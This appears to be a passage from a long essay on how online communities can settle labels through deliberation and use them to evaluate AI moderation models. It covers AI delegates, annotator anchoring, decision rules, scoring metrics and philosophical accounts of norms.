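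Delegates had more influence when instructed to write longer messages, cooperate less or state exact figures. Speaking later also increased their influence. Among five models, Claude Opus 5 gained the most influence and Mistral Large the least. Telling a delegate to argue logically instead of through personal stories made no significant difference.

Members who know how to instruct a delegate could therefore shift a decision towards their own view without having a better argument. In the study with real people, 80% were moderately or extremely worried about such manipulation. A forum could give all delegates the same model and word limit and have them speak in random order. It is harder to make delegates equally stubborn, and members have a reason to ask for stubborn ones. Participants with less cooperative delegates were more inclined than average to prefer using a delegate over speaking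 for themselves.

Delegates may also agree too easily. In 1,000 earlier simulations, Anthis and colleagues had agents write a policy in ordinary language, and every debate ended at the first opportunity because the agents already agreed. The researchers switched to budgets because more money for one priority means less for another. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) reports the same tendency in a comparison with human groups.

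*From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) tested AI agents against a 2017 deliberative poll in which South Koreans discussed whether to finish building two nuclear reactors. The researchers built 498 agents from participants' answers to the first survey and had them debate in groups of six. The agents reproduced neither the panel's starting opinions nor its later changes of mind.

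Interviews should give a delegate more information than survey records do, and Anthis and colleagues' participants generally thought that their delegates had represented them accurately. But a delegate also has to predict whether its member would accept a good argument from another delegate. An agreement between delegates is therefore a prediction about what the members would agree to, and a forum can test it by asking them. Delegates could sort through hundreds of disputed comments and find the arguments on each side, leaving the members to discuss the most important cases and choose the labels.

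### A first-draft labeller

*Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and Blanco-Murillo, 2026) studied how a model's drafts affected 18 annotators who marked events in surveillance-style videos and labelled them, for example as "normal" or "abnormal". Each annotator worked on five videos from scratch and five that a model had already divided and labelled.

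The drafts reduced the average time per video from 190 to 146 seconds, or 23%. They also raised agreement between pairs of annotators from 0.62 to 0.67, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Annotators' end times for the same event varied about 40% less when they started from a draft. The variety of event labels, measured by entropy, hardly changed, falling from 1.18 to 1.17. Gutiérrez and colleagues conclude that the drafts mainly helped people place the start and end of events, without greatly reducing the variety of labels. They add that their pilot was too small to rule out subtler effects.

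The entropy figures are weak evidence that annotators still disagreed. The researchers calculated entropy from the share of each video that received each label, combining all the annotators in a condition. If everyone labels the first half of a video "normal" and the second half "abnormal", entropy is high although nobody disagrees. Entropy also stays the same if the split changes from 60% "normal" and 40% "abnormal" to the reverse, so it could miss a large shift towards the model's view.

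The edit record is more informative. Annotators accepted only 24% of the model's segments unchanged and relabelled half of them, so they weren't just clicking "accept". But they never deleted a segment, so the model may have influenced what they treated as an event, even when they changed the label.

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* found a much stronger effect in a larger experiment with text. Crowd workers assigned themes to quotations from conversations in New York about Covid-19 and vaccines. The five annotators of each quotation unanimously chose only 8% of the labels GPT-4 had suggested when they worked without seeing the suggestions, but 38% when those labels were already highlighted on the screen. Telling annotators that the suggestions came from AI made little difference.

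The suggestions also changed what the labels seemed to show about the community. A majority of annotators found 19 quotations in which people based vaccine decisions on data with the suggestions, and only four without them. A health department that relied on the labels made with suggestions might have planned a campaign around statistics for residents who rarely mentioned data.

Drafts are most useful when labelling involves tedious work, such as marking the exact second an event begins. They didn't speed up the text annotators, who only had to choose themes. A forum member who labels a comment with one click has even less time to save.

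### The circularity objection

If a model helps produce the labels that a community uses to test it, the test partly measures the model's influence on the people judging it. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, GPT-4 had an average F1 score of 0.47 against labels people chose alone, and 0.79 against labels they chose after seeing its suggestions. GPT-4's labels were the same in both tests. Its suggestions may have improved some of the annotators' labels, but the score can't show whether they did.

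A questioner, mediator or delegate can have the same effect less visibly. The Socratic chatbot spread its overly strict interpretation of "expressed" without proposing a label. A mediator chooses the wording that people vote on. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) models how a small bias in such a system can grow as people repeatedly exchange views through it. Tessler and colleagues looked for this kind of influence in the Habermas Machine and found no significant link between the slant of its statements and people's changes of opinion. This result is reassuring, but it covers only one system and a limited set of questions.

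Agreement among members does not prove that they reached it independently. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) describes an experiment in which people and AI agents developed shared ways of describing things. Under some conditions, the groups converged strongly on expressions that were more abstract and less grounded in human experience. An outsider could mistake this for a consensus that people had reached by themselves.

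One reply comes from *Technohybridism* (2026), which argues that a model's output gains normative force only when people take it up, evaluate it and correct it. That seems right about where a norm's authority comes from, since members can adopt a good rule whoever drafted it. But it doesn't make the test reliable, because people take up suggestions so readily. Members influence each other too, but the model is the system being tested and, unlike any member, it can take part in every discussion at once, so it may push every group towards the same mistake.

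Several safeguards answer part of the objection:

- **Unaided test labels.** Members label the test items, and discuss them if necessary, before seeing any model's output. A forum that needs thousands of labels for training can use AI drafts for those and keep a few hundred test items free of them.
- **A different model.** The model that helps with labelling should not be the one under test. This is only a partial remedy because models resemble each other. When the researchers scored Llama's labels against GPT-4's, the average F1 was 0.62, higher than either model's score against people working alone.
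- **A group without AI.** Comparing separate groups is a good check on a discussion, but if they all use the same mediator, they may agree because of it. At least one group should work without a model.
- **A record of changes.** Keeping each person's first label, the model's suggestion and the final label lets members see how often people moved towards the model, and review the reasons in those cases.
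- **Human approval.** Members should be able to correct a delegate's account of their views and reject a mediator's draft. This protects them from misrepresentation, though they can still approve a suggestion merely because it came first.

When members label test items without seeing a model's output, the model can't directly influence those labels, but members may already have learned its standards elsewhere. The Dutch Wikipedia editors, for example, may have done so while revising their quality scale alongside a model's ratings. A community that plans to introduce AI can label some items beforehand and write down its reasons, then compare later labels with these.

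## Settling on a label and scoring an AI system against it

Whether or not a model helps with the discussion, members need a rule for ending it. The rule determines how much one person's objection counts, and it can change which label the group records. Five rules are common:

| Rule | A lone dissenter | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | Can block the label until the others persuade them or give way | Longest, and the group may never reach a label |
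| No remaining objection | Can demand an answer, but can't block the label once the group has given a good one | Short unless somebody objects |
| Vote after discussion | Can argue, then loses the vote | Short, because the group can vote at any point |
| Large majority, such as 80% | Loses the vote in a group of five or more, though several dissenters together can block the label | Usually between a simple vote and unanimity |
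| Recorded failure to agree | Keeps their view on record without anyone overruling it | As short as the group likes, but the item has no single label |

### What the rules do to dissenters

The best evidence on unanimity comes from juries. For the Scottish Government's *Scottish jury research*, 64 mock juries of 12 or 15 people discussed a rape or assault trial. Juries that had to be unanimous took 54 minutes on average, compared with 37 for those that needed only a simple majority, but they didn't raise significantly more points of evidence. In some of the longest discussions, jurors gradually changed their minds, while in others two camps disagreed from the start and grew frustrated.

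Jurors who had to be unanimous were slightly more likely to feel fully involved in the decision (92% compared with 86%). They were also more confident that the verdict was right (87% compared with 76%). This is weak evidence that their verdicts were better, because people tend to trust a verdict they agree with, and unanimity leaves fewer people who disagree.

A group that doesn't need everyone's vote can stop listening to members who disagree. *Revisiting the Unanimity Requirement* (Diamond, Rose and Murphy, 2005) analysed videos of 50 real civil juries in Arizona, where six of the eight jurors can decide a case. Sixteen juries reached verdicts that at least one juror opposed. In one, the foreperson told a dissenter "we are going to ignore you", and the others settled the damages largely without that juror.

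The dissenters had defensible reasons. Diamond and colleagues found none who justified their position by misremembering the evidence or misunderstanding the law. In one case, the dissenter correctly understood a confusing instruction that the majority misunderstood, but the jury stopped discussing it once a vote showed that the majority could win. The judges recorded how they would have decided, and in the cases with dissenters they agreed with the majority in eight and with the dissenters in six. Judges make mistakes too, and all 50 juries used the same rule, so the study can't show how many verdicts a unanimity rule would have changed.

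A large-majority rule mainly helps groups with one or two holdouts. Diamond and colleagues estimate that accepting ten votes out of twelve would reduce the share of American criminal juries that hang from 6.2% to 3.6%. Most hung juries have at least three dissenters. Such a rule also needs a default. If the cycling forum leaves a comment up unless 80% of members support removing it, any three of ten members can keep it up.

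The "no remaining objection" rule is meant to protect dissenters without giving each of them a veto. *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (Resnick, 2014) explains how a version of it works at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet. The chair asks whether anyone can't live with a proposal, and why. The group must consider each objection and give a reasoned answer, but it doesn't have to change the proposal, so one stubborn person can't stop the work. A hundred supporters also can't override five people with a good objection just by outnumbering them. If a dissenter gives up from exhaustion, the group still has to answer the objection.

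Deciding whether an answer is good enough gives the chair a lot of power. Engineers can check a proposal against technical requirements, but a forum moderator has less to judge by when members dispute what "hostile" means. Members should therefore be able to appeal, as they can in the task force.

Silence is also hard to interpret. *The Rule of Non-Opposition* distinguishes approving a decision from consenting to it, and argues that deciding by non-opposition suits groups that want to avoid dividing. But members may also be silent because they never saw the item, which could be true of the many Wikibench edits that only one person labelled. A forum could require at least three people to look at an item before treating silence as consent.

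Whatever decision rule a forum uses, members should have its written rules in front of them. In 14 of the 64 Scottish juries, somebody claimed that the accused had to prove his innocence, and in six of those nobody challenged it. The researchers cite evidence that a written series of questions leading to a verdict helps jurors apply the law. A forum could give members a similar list of questions, such as whether a comment contains an insult, whom it targets and whether an exception applies.

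A practical combination is to ask for objections first, hold a private vote if any remain, and mark the item as disputed if the vote is close. The group should choose its rule before it sees the items, so that members can't pick whichever rule helps their side.

### What to record

Suppose ten members of the cycling forum judge four comments. Nine would remove the first, six the second, four the third and one the fourth. Then somebody points out that the second comment quotes an insult in order to object to it, and that the forum's rules exempt such quotations. After discussion, the group removes only the first comment. Its record for the second might look like this:

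| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Consensus label | Keep |
| Individual labels before discussion | 6 remove, 4 keep |
| Private labels after discussion | 2 remove, 8 keep |
| Reason | The rules allow members to quote an insult in order to criticise it |
| Confidence | 7 sure, 3 unsure |
| Dissent | Two members think the comment repeats more of the insult than it needed to |
| Decision rule | Objections answered, then a private vote |
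| Review | In one year, or when the rule on insults changes |

The note on dissent identifies a question that the exemption leaves open, namely how much of an insult a member may repeat.

Without these details, a group can look more united than it was. On one Arizona jury, the foreperson disagreed with the verdict but signed the form for everyone, which made the verdict officially unanimous. She said her vote made no difference because the others had the six votes they needed.

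Fleisig and colleagues recommend that projects also document how they chose annotators, how many items each person labelled, and why they discarded any data. They warn that detailed records can threaten the privacy of people in small groups. A forum can publish the labels and reasons without names, but it should check that the reasons don't identify anyone.

### Agreement as truth, and labels that never expire

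In *The Consensus Trap*, Munir and colleagues criticise treating agreement as truth. They argue that majority votes silence minorities and that agreement scores make this worse, because dropping unusual annotators or labels raises the score. A model can then appear accurate while failing the people whose labels were outvoted or dropped. They cite research in which changing the make-up of a simulated jury of annotators changed 14% of decisions about whether comments were toxic.

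Labels reached through deliberation avoid part of this problem. Most of the forum's members first wanted to remove the second comment, but a minority with a good reason prevailed and the forum kept it. Munir and colleagues also favour discussion, citing a study of hate speech in conflict zones where disagreement reached 71%. They argue that only local experts talking to each other could resolve that disagreement.

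But if a group discusses an item and then ignores its dissenters, its label has the same problem as a majority vote. It may be even more misleading, because people will assume the group considered every objection. The make-up of the panel matters in discussions too, so the record should include any dissent and describe who took part.

In the Twitter experiment by Röttger and colleagues, detailed guidelines produced high agreement without excluding anyone, so Munir and colleagues go too far when they claim that high agreement requires eliminating divergent annotators or labels. Munir and colleagues also call standard performance scores "hallucinations" because these rest on the assumption of a single, stable truth. A forum can avoid that assumption by reporting exactly what it measured, such as how often a model matched the labels that ten members settled on in March under the rules then in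 force.

Munir and colleagues use the term "snapshot fallacy" for treating a label as a lasting fact when it reflects the time at which people gave it. For example, image tags about race and weight became more common during periods of social unrest and stayed in the datasets afterwards. The same criticism applies fully to labels that a community has deliberated over. Munir and colleagues recommend keeping dated versions of labels and renegotiating them with the communities they describe.

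If the forum repealed its exemption for quotations, the label on the second comment would be out of date. Because the record includes reasons, members could find every label that relied on the exemption and reconsider only those. If the record held only majority labels without reasons, they would have to review the whole dataset again.

Norms can also change without anyone rewriting a rule, and searching the reasons won't reveal that. To detect such changes, members could relabel a random sample each year without seeing the old labels. If five of 50 labels change, relabeling the whole dataset would probably change between 4% and 21% of its labels. Some of those changes will be ordinary inconsistency, so members should ask why each label changed before replacing it.

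### Two models, two winners

Now suppose the forum is choosing between two moderation models. Model X removes the first two comments, and model Y removes only the first:

| Comment | Members who would remove it | Majority label | Consensus label | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 9 of 10 | Remove | Remove | Remove | Remove |
| Second | 6 of 10 | Remove | Keep | Remove | Keep |
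| Third | 4 of 10 | Keep | Keep | Keep | Keep |
| Fourth | 1 of 10 | Keep | Keep | Keep | Keep |

X matches all four majority labels and three of the four consensus labels, while Y matches three majority labels and all four consensus labels. The forum could also calculate how often each model agrees with individual members' first labels. X agrees with nine members on the first comment, six on the second, six on the third and nine on the fourth, which is 30 of 40 labels, or 75%. Y agrees with nine, four, six and nine, which is 28 of 40, or 70%.

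The models differ only on the second comment, so the forum's label for that comment determines which model scores higher. Adding a thousand comments on which the models agree would bring their scores closer but couldn't reverse their order. The two rankings of ORES and Revert-Risk differed for a similar reason, since one used editors' labels and the other used reverts.

X seems to win two of the three tests, but two of the tests use the same labels, which members gave before anyone mentioned the exemption. Average agreement with individuals also always favours the majority's answer. A model that only answers yes or no gets the highest possible average, here 75%, by giving that answer every time. If the forum uses the private labels from after the discussion, and only those for the second comment have changed, X's average falls to 65% and Y's rises to 80%.

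The rule for settling labels can also change the result. If the group had voted without discussion and required 80% support for removal, it would have removed only the first comment. Y would have scored higher even though nobody had noticed the exemption. If the group had failed to agree on the second comment and left it out of the test, both models would have scored 3 of 3. If the forum repeals the exemption, X will score higher than Y without any change to either model.

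The consensus labels are better for judging which model follows the forum's rules, because the six members who wanted to remove the second comment had overlooked a rule. The first labels are more useful for predicting which decisions will surprise members who haven't read the discussion.

A forum with little time could discuss only the comments that the models label differently, without telling members which model chose which label. That is enough to choose between the models, but the forum would still need a random sample to find mistakes the models share.

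### Scoring against a label distribution

Many models give a probability instead of a yes or no, and a forum can compare this with the spread of its members' labels. The simplest measure is the Manhattan distance, which adds up the absolute differences between the predicted and actual shares for each label. Suppose model Z gives the four comments removal probabilities of 85%, 60%, 40% and 15%. For the first comment, members split 90% to 10% and Z predicted 85% to 15%, so the distance is 0.05 + 0.05, or 0.10. The distance is zero for the second and third comments and 0.10 for the fourth, for an average of 0.05.

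If X's and Y's answers are treated as probabilities of 0% or 100%, X's average distance is 0.50 and Y's is 0.60. A model that gave every comment a 50% chance of removal would also score 0.50, although it would be useless for moderation. The measure therefore shows how well a model predicts disagreement, which is a different skill from making good decisions.

Another common measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ *p* log₂(*p*/*q*), where *p* is the share of members who chose a label and *q* is the model's probability for it. It is zero for a perfect prediction and rises sharply when a model is wrongly certain. Z scores about 0.016 on the first comment. X's score is infinite because X gave "keep" a probability of zero and one member chose it. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) reports that models trained on full distributions had lower KL divergence than models trained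 on majority votes, and uncertainty that tracked people's disagreement more closely.

Cross-entropy, a related measure, is harder to interpret because even a perfect prediction doesn't score zero. A perfect prediction would score 0.47 on the first comment and 0.97 on the second, only because members were more divided about the second. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a disagreement-prediction competition that dropped cross-entropy after earlier research found its behavior counterintuitive.

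The competition used Manhattan distance for some tasks and Wasserstein distance for ratings on a scale. *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (2025), a paper on one of the entries, defines Wasserstein distance as the minimum cost of turning one distribution into the other. In one example, Steve says "hi!" and someone replies "hi". Four people rated the reply's sarcasm from 1 to 6, giving it 1, 1, 2 and 3. A model that predicts all 4s and one that predicts all 6s have the same Manhattan distance, because neither predicted a rating that anyone chose. Their Wasserstein distances are 2.25 and 4.25, because 6 is further than 4 from the ratings people gave.

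Leonardelli and colleagues also had entrants predict the label each annotator gave. A forum could use this task to check whether a model repeatedly misjudges the same members. It couldn't check this with a distribution of labels, which doesn't record who gave which label.

Testing a model against a distribution of labels requires many labels per item. If 60% of a large forum would remove a comment, the share in a random sample of ten members has a standard error of about 15 percentage points. It's also best to test a model on people whose labels it hasn't learned from. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) retrained models on labels from 80 of 100 annotators and tested them against the other 20, and its conclusions held.

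A distribution is the better test when the forum wants to predict members' reactions, for example to send divisive comments to a human moderator or to let people set their own filters. It also suits items on which members still disagree after discussion, since a single label would count one side's view as an error. But it is a poor test of whether a model follows a rule that members had overlooked. Z perfectly predicts the six-to-four split on the second comment, but six of those ten people had missed the exemption. If the forum wants to test predictions of disagreement, it should use the labels from after the discussion.

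### From a score to a decision

Even if a system predicts members' labels perfectly, the forum still has to decide which comments to remove. If the forum removes every comment that Z rates above 50%, Z removes the same comments as X, and if the threshold is 70%, it removes the same comments as Y. Z's distance from the members' labels is the same at both thresholds.

The right threshold depends on how bad each kind of error is. Suppose members think that removing a comment that follows the rules is three times as bad as leaving up one that breaks them. They should remove a comment only if it is at least three times as likely to break the rules as not, a threshold of 75%. This calculation uses the probability that a comment breaks the rules, which can differ from the share of members who would remove it, as it did for the second comment, which six in ten would have removed even though it broke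 no rule.

A model can also be highly accurate and still make many mistakes. Suppose a forum gets 10,000 comments a day and 100 of them break the rules. A model that catches 90 of these and wrongly flags 2% of the rest is 97.9% accurate, while one that never flags anything is 99% accurate. If the first model deletes whatever it flags, it will delete 198 acceptable comments a day to remove 90 bad ones. If it only sends them to moderators, they can check 288 comments instead of 10,000, though they will miss ten violations. Members could reasonably reject automatic deletion but accept using the model to choose which comments moderators check.

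The errors may also mostly affect one group. If 50 of 1,000 test comments are in a dialect, and the model misjudges 30 of those and 10 of the other 950, it is right 96% of the time overall but only 40% of the time on the dialect comments. Members have to decide whether they can accept that difference, however high the overall score is.

Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, treat such choices as collective decisions, drawing on social choice theory, the study of how groups can combine conflicting preferences. In their account, a group first decides whether anyone should build or use an AI system for a particular purpose. It then decides on the data, the labels, the type of model, what developers train it to do and, finally, whether the system is good enough to use. A community that only supplies labels therefore has no say in most of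 the choices that shape the system.

Bachmann and colleagues propose that people agree on measures and minimum scores before development begins. They suggest setting each number at the median of everyone's proposals, which limits the influence of extreme answers. Suppose five members would accept wrongful removal rates of 1%, 2%, 3%, 5% and 20%. The median is 3% and the mean is 6.2%. If the last member raises their proposal to 60% to get a looser limit, the mean rises to 14.2% but the median stays at 3%. Snohomish County's assembly could have used this method when its members disagreed over whether the maximum error rate should be 5% or 15%.

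Setting each limit separately can produce a combination that no model can meet, such as very few wrongful removals and almost no missed violations. Bachmann and colleagues regard choosing measures and thresholds together as an open problem. A forum could compare the results of several existing models and discuss which combination it prefers.

The group may also have to decide whether a system has passed. Suppose the forum requires 95% agreement with its consensus labels and a model matches them on 188 of 200 comments. The model scores 94%, but the standard error is about 1.7 percentage points, so its true rate could easily be above 95%. Members can label more comments, or agree beforehand that a model fails unless it clearly exceeds the threshold.

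Bachmann and colleagues want a separate decision for each use of a system, so approval to flag comments wouldn't include approval to delete them. They also suggest comparing what a system does with and without the community's input. A forum could show members both sets of decisions without saying which is which. If most members prefer the decisions made without their input, something has gone wrong in how the developers used that input.

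They haven't tried these proposals with a real community, and they leave open who should count as a stakeholder and how much weight to give each person. They acknowledge that people may need discussion and expert advice before they can form a view on technical choices.

A forum may also reject a model that passes every test, because its members want a person to be answerable for each removal or because its moderators already cope well without help. Testing the model on labelled comments doesn't address either reason, so members have to discuss them separately.

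## What a community's agreement can and cannot justify

If a moderation model matches all of the cycling forum's consensus labels, it does what the members agreed it should do. The claim that it therefore does the right thing depends on an argument with two premises and a conclusion:

1. An AI system that acts within a community should respect the community's norms.
2. Members settle what a norm requires in a new case by reasoning together under fair conditions.
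3. So the members' agreement is the standard for the system.

If there are norms that nobody should respect, a community's agreement on what those norms require can't justify following them. And if members can reason fairly and still misunderstand their own norm, their agreement is good evidence of what the norm requires, but it can still be wrong.

### Why respect a norm?

People often feel bound by norms, but some norms result from injustice and help to continue it. In *The Moral Force of Socially Constructed Norms*, the philosopher Laura Valentini therefore asks when the mere existence of a norm gives anyone a duty to follow it. Valentini argues that we owe respect to other people's commitments, provided these are morally permissible, authentic and not too burdensome for us to respect. Klosko, in *Obligations and Respect for Social Norms*, gives the example of a visitor who takes off his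 shoes in a Hindu temple. He isn't persuaded by the reasons for the practice, but he can see that the people there care deeply about it.

A company that runs a moderation tool for the cycling forum is in a similar position. It may find the ban on advertising fussy, but it has a reason to enforce the ban because the members care about it. The duty falls on the people who build and run the tool, so the argument doesn't depend on whether software can have duties. Valentini's conditions also limit the duty, which is weaker if members put up with a rule only because the forum's founder bans anyone who questions it.

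A shared norm also seems to be more than a set of matching opinions. Stahl (2024), in *Social Norms and Obligation*, imagines a speaker who never wears a tie and is about to visit a university where several people each think speakers should wear one. Stahl doubts that this gives the speaker much reason to comply, even if those people discover that they agree, whereas a norm they had accepted together would. A norm can also exist even if hardly anyone likes it. At Stahl's university, doctoral candidates must address each examiner as "highly learned opponent". Stahl finds this slightly silly and suspects colleagues do too, but they all expect candidates to do it. Surveying private opinions could therefore lead researchers to miss a norm or to infer one that doesn't exist.

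### Who should decide a new case

Even if the company should respect the ban on advertising, someone has to decide whether the ban covers a repair-shop owner who answers a question about brakes and then mentions the shop. The forum could leave that decision to its moderators, or to a model that predicts what members would say.

Heidari and Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, argue that even a perfect prediction of a decision could not replace making it. They are writing about who should choose research priorities, but the argument also applies to a community's decisions. If an AI model could predict an election with certainty, people would still need to hold the election, because the result gets its authority from citizens deliberating and voting. Heidari and Mohseni accept that people can delegate routine choices if they keep control of the standards.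 On this view, the forum should discuss disputed types of comment and can leave the rest to a model.

The comparison with elections assumes that labels work like votes. A candidate wins because people voted that way, but a jury that convicts an innocent person has made a mistake, even if it followed every rule. An agreed label could be like an election result, which the agreement itself settles, or like a verdict, which can be wrong even when everyone followed the rules.

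### Do members find the answer or make it?

Suppose that in March the forum's members agree that replies like the repair-shop owner's count as advertising, and the AI system removes the reply. In June, under the same written rule, they discuss the question again and agree that such replies are helpful advice.

Jean-Jacques Rousseau, writing in 1762, would have treated both agreements as attempts to find an answer that already existed. He contrasted the "will of all", which adds up what people want for themselves, with the "general will", which aims at the common interest. A shop owner who votes to allow advertising because it brings in customers adds only to the will of all. To help find the general will, the owner has to ask whether advertising would be good for the forum. Rousseau thought that when citizens vote on this kind of question, the majority's answer reveals the general will, and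 those who voted the other way were mistaken. He added that this holds only while most citizens still care about the common interest.

People who want to settle labels through discussion can't easily cite Rousseau for support. He wanted citizens to be well informed, but he thought they would decide best without communicating with each other, because communication would lead them to form factions and vote as blocs. This is closer to collecting independent labels than to holding a discussion. He also thought the general will could settle only general rules, so the forum could use it to define advertising but not to judge a particular reply.

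Habermas's "discourse principle" holds that a norm is valid only if everyone it might affect could agree to it in a rational discussion, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas*. Anyone may join such a discussion, question or introduce any claim, and express their needs, and nobody may use pressure to stop them. The agreement a group actually reaches doesn't by itself make a norm valid, because the test is what people *could* agree to under these conditions. Validity also doesn't exist independently of any possible agreement, and Habermas (1998) denies that his theory can describe moral validity "in realist terms".

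Christopher McMahon objects to the idea that a group's joint judgement makes a norm valid. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, on this view members would have to suspend their own judgement until everyone else had spoken, so they would have no reason to judge the norm from their own perspective. Labels would have the same problem if a comment broke a rule only because the group agreed that it did, since a member who labelled it before the group had agreed would have nothing to be right or wrong about.

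In *Joint Commitment*, Margaret Gilbert (2015) explains how people could make a norm together. If Bob says "Shall we dance?" and Lily answers "Yes! Let's", both have openly shown that they are ready to commit, and both know it. They now have a joint commitment that neither can normally cancel alone, and each has standing to object if the other walks off. Gilbert thinks social rules and conventions rest on commitments like this.

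Valentini doubts that all norms involve a joint commitment. In an example that Stahl quotes, someone who skips a queue would be puzzled to hear that they had violated a joint commitment, because they don't remember making one. Most of the forum's members likewise took no part in the discussion about the shop owner. Gilbert can partly answer this, because one commitment can authorise others. If Jane tells Tom "You decide where we go" and he says "Okay!", his choice commits them both. Members would therefore share a panel's commitment if they had agreed to let it settle labels, but not otherwise.

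The three accounts have different implications for the shop owner's reply:

| Account | What members did in March | Was removing the reply a mistake? |
|---|---|---|
| Rousseau | Estimated what the common interest required | Yes, if the June estimate is better |
| Habermas | Claimed that everyone affected could accept the decision | Yes, if the June discussion produced better reasons or included people who had no say in March |
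| Gilbert | Made a commitment together | No, because the commitment held until members replaced it together |

Discussion can lead members to an answer already in their rules or to a new one, depending on the label. Most members wanted to remove the comment that quoted an insult because they had forgotten an exemption in their own rules, and discussion helped them find it. The rule on advertising may not have covered shop owners who give advice, in which case the members had to create an answer.

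The reasons members recorded can help tell these cases apart. If the June reasons point to something that was already true in March, such as an earlier decision or the purpose of the rule, the March label was a mistake and the forum should correct it. If they express a new view of what the forum should be like, the March label was right for its time, and it would be unfair to count a model's March decision as an error.

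Joint commitments may also make mistakes harder to correct. On Gilbert's account, scientists who are jointly committed to a belief are obliged not to question it, which could explain why change sometimes comes from outsiders. Andersen (2017) uses the history of a famous mathematical proof to dispute this explanation. A forum can guard against the problem without settling that debate. The review date in each label's record lets members reopen the question without seeming disloyal, and the forum can ask some newcomers to label the item again.

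### Accuracy and fairness

A member who still thinks a label is wrong may ask why they should accept it. One answer is that the group is likely to be right. Another is that the procedure treated everyone fairly, whether or not it produced the right label.

Suppose a coin toss would settle the forum's disputed comments correctly half the time, a panel of members 70% of the time, and an experienced moderator 80% of the time. The moderator should decide if only accuracy matters, but if only equal treatment matters, the coin is as good as the panel because it gives nobody more influence than anyone else. Most members would probably be unhappy with the coin because it ignores their reasons.

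The philosopher David Estlund combines the two answers in a view he calls "epistemic proceduralism". He argues that a decision has authority if it comes from a procedure that tends to do better than chance and that people could accept from any reasonable point of view. Knowing more than others doesn't by itself give someone the right to rule them. So if some members reasonably doubt that the moderator knows best, the panel should decide, even though it is less accurate. On Estlund's view, members who lose a vote can still think the panel got a label wrong while accepting that moderators should act on it, whereas Rousseau asks them to conclude that they were mistaken.

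The political theorist Hélène Landemore makes a stronger case for the accuracy of groups. She argues that including many different people tends to produce better decisions than relying on a few experts, because people with different backgrounds notice different things. She draws on Lu Hong and Scott Page's theorem that, under certain conditions, a randomly chosen, diverse group solves problems better than a group of the best individual problem solvers.

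The theorem assumes that everyone agrees on which of two solutions is better. This is reasonable when members have misread a friendly greeting, because most of them will recognise the right reading once somebody explains it. But members who want blunt advice and members who want a gentle tone may not see each other's proposals as improvements. For disputes like that, the case for discussion has to rest mainly on fairness.

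### When discussion falls short of the ideal

Real discussions don't meet Habermas's conditions. Members differ in status, confidence and free time, and some go along with the group without being persuaded. If a minority agrees only under pressure, its commitment isn't authentic, so on Valentini's account the agreement has a weaker claim to respect. The minority has less protection on Gilbert's account, because people who make an agreement can demand that the others keep it, whatever the circumstances in which they made it. But those circumstances can still affect what each person ought to do, all things considered.

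Private votes reduce the pressure, but they don't help people who have stopped expecting anything better. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) cites work by Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum on how people's preferences adapt to what is available to them. Blind members who have never had image descriptions on the forum may honestly say they don't mind going without. Giving them descriptions for a month before the vote would be a better test than asking the same question again in secret.

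Defenders of deliberation can reply that an ideal is useful even if nobody meets it, because members can point to the condition a discussion violated and hold a better discussion. The realistic alternatives, such as letting one moderator decide, often violate more of the conditions. This reply gives a good reason to keep discussing, but it weakens the conclusion of the argument, because if the standard is what members *could* agree to under ideal conditions, their actual agreement is only an estimate of that.

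*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* suggests that when no actual agreement covers a case, systems could follow norms that people *would* agree to. This avoids a lot of negotiation, but someone has to work out what people would agree to. If a developer or a model does that unchecked, community members lose the authority that Heidari and Mohseni want them to keep. Members should at least be able to review a sample of these decisions and overrule them.

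### People outside the community

Members can also agree to something that mainly harms other people. Suppose the cycling forum allows videos of drivers who overtake too closely, and its new AI system reads the number plates and adds the drivers' names. Every member might approve, but the drivers had no say, and an angry cyclist could turn up at one of their homes.

*Aligned with Whom?* (2022) distinguishes a system that serves its operator's goals from one that serves society's goals, which include avoiding harm to others. A system can fail society because its operator violates existing norms, or because those norms don't cover a harm that AI has newly made possible. The drivers' case probably involves a new harm. When the forum first allowed videos, members could rarely find out who a driver was, so they had no need for a rule against naming drivers.

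Habermas's principle covers everyone a norm affects, so it includes the drivers. A forum can't invite them all, and Habermas allows participants to imagine the views of people who are absent. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this could let two people stand in for everyone affected, including people not yet born. Their discussion would hardly differ from one person thinking alone. The forum could do better by asking a few drivers.

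Whether the drivers' objections should override what members want depends partly on how much harm the system does. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* suggests that groups that disagree can each use their own system if it has little effect on outsiders. Where the harm is substantial, the paper favours standards that users can justify to each person affected, on grounds that nobody could reasonably reject. A driver could reasonably reject the naming feature, because it exposes people to harassment and the forum could easily blur the plates instead. That objection should override the members' agreement. A driver who cannot be identified and simply dislikes appearing in a video about bad driving has a weaker case.

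Some decisions about AI affect almost everyone, so no community can make them alone. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, an essay by Landemore and Audrey Tang (2026), proposes a citizens' assembly to help decide how fast AI development should go. The assembly would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of AI companies and national governments.

### Agreeing on how to agree

Members also need to agree on a procedure for reaching agreement. If they need a second procedure to choose the first, they will need a third to choose the second, and so on without end. The choice of procedure matters because the same judgements can lead to different labels depending on how the group combines them, as in the discursive dilemma.

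Rousseau's solution was a single unanimous agreement to form a political community, after which the majority's decisions bind everyone. People who reject the founding agreement don't become members, and people who later choose to live in the country consent to its rule by doing so. Treating staying as consent is more plausible for a forum than for a country, because a forum is easier to leave. But a member whose friends are all there has a lot to lose by leaving, and may stay without approving of the procedure.

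Estlund asks whether people could accept the procedure from every reasonable point of view, not whether everyone has actually consented to it. Someone then has to judge which points of view are reasonable. In practice, a forum can start with the procedure it already has and let members propose changes.

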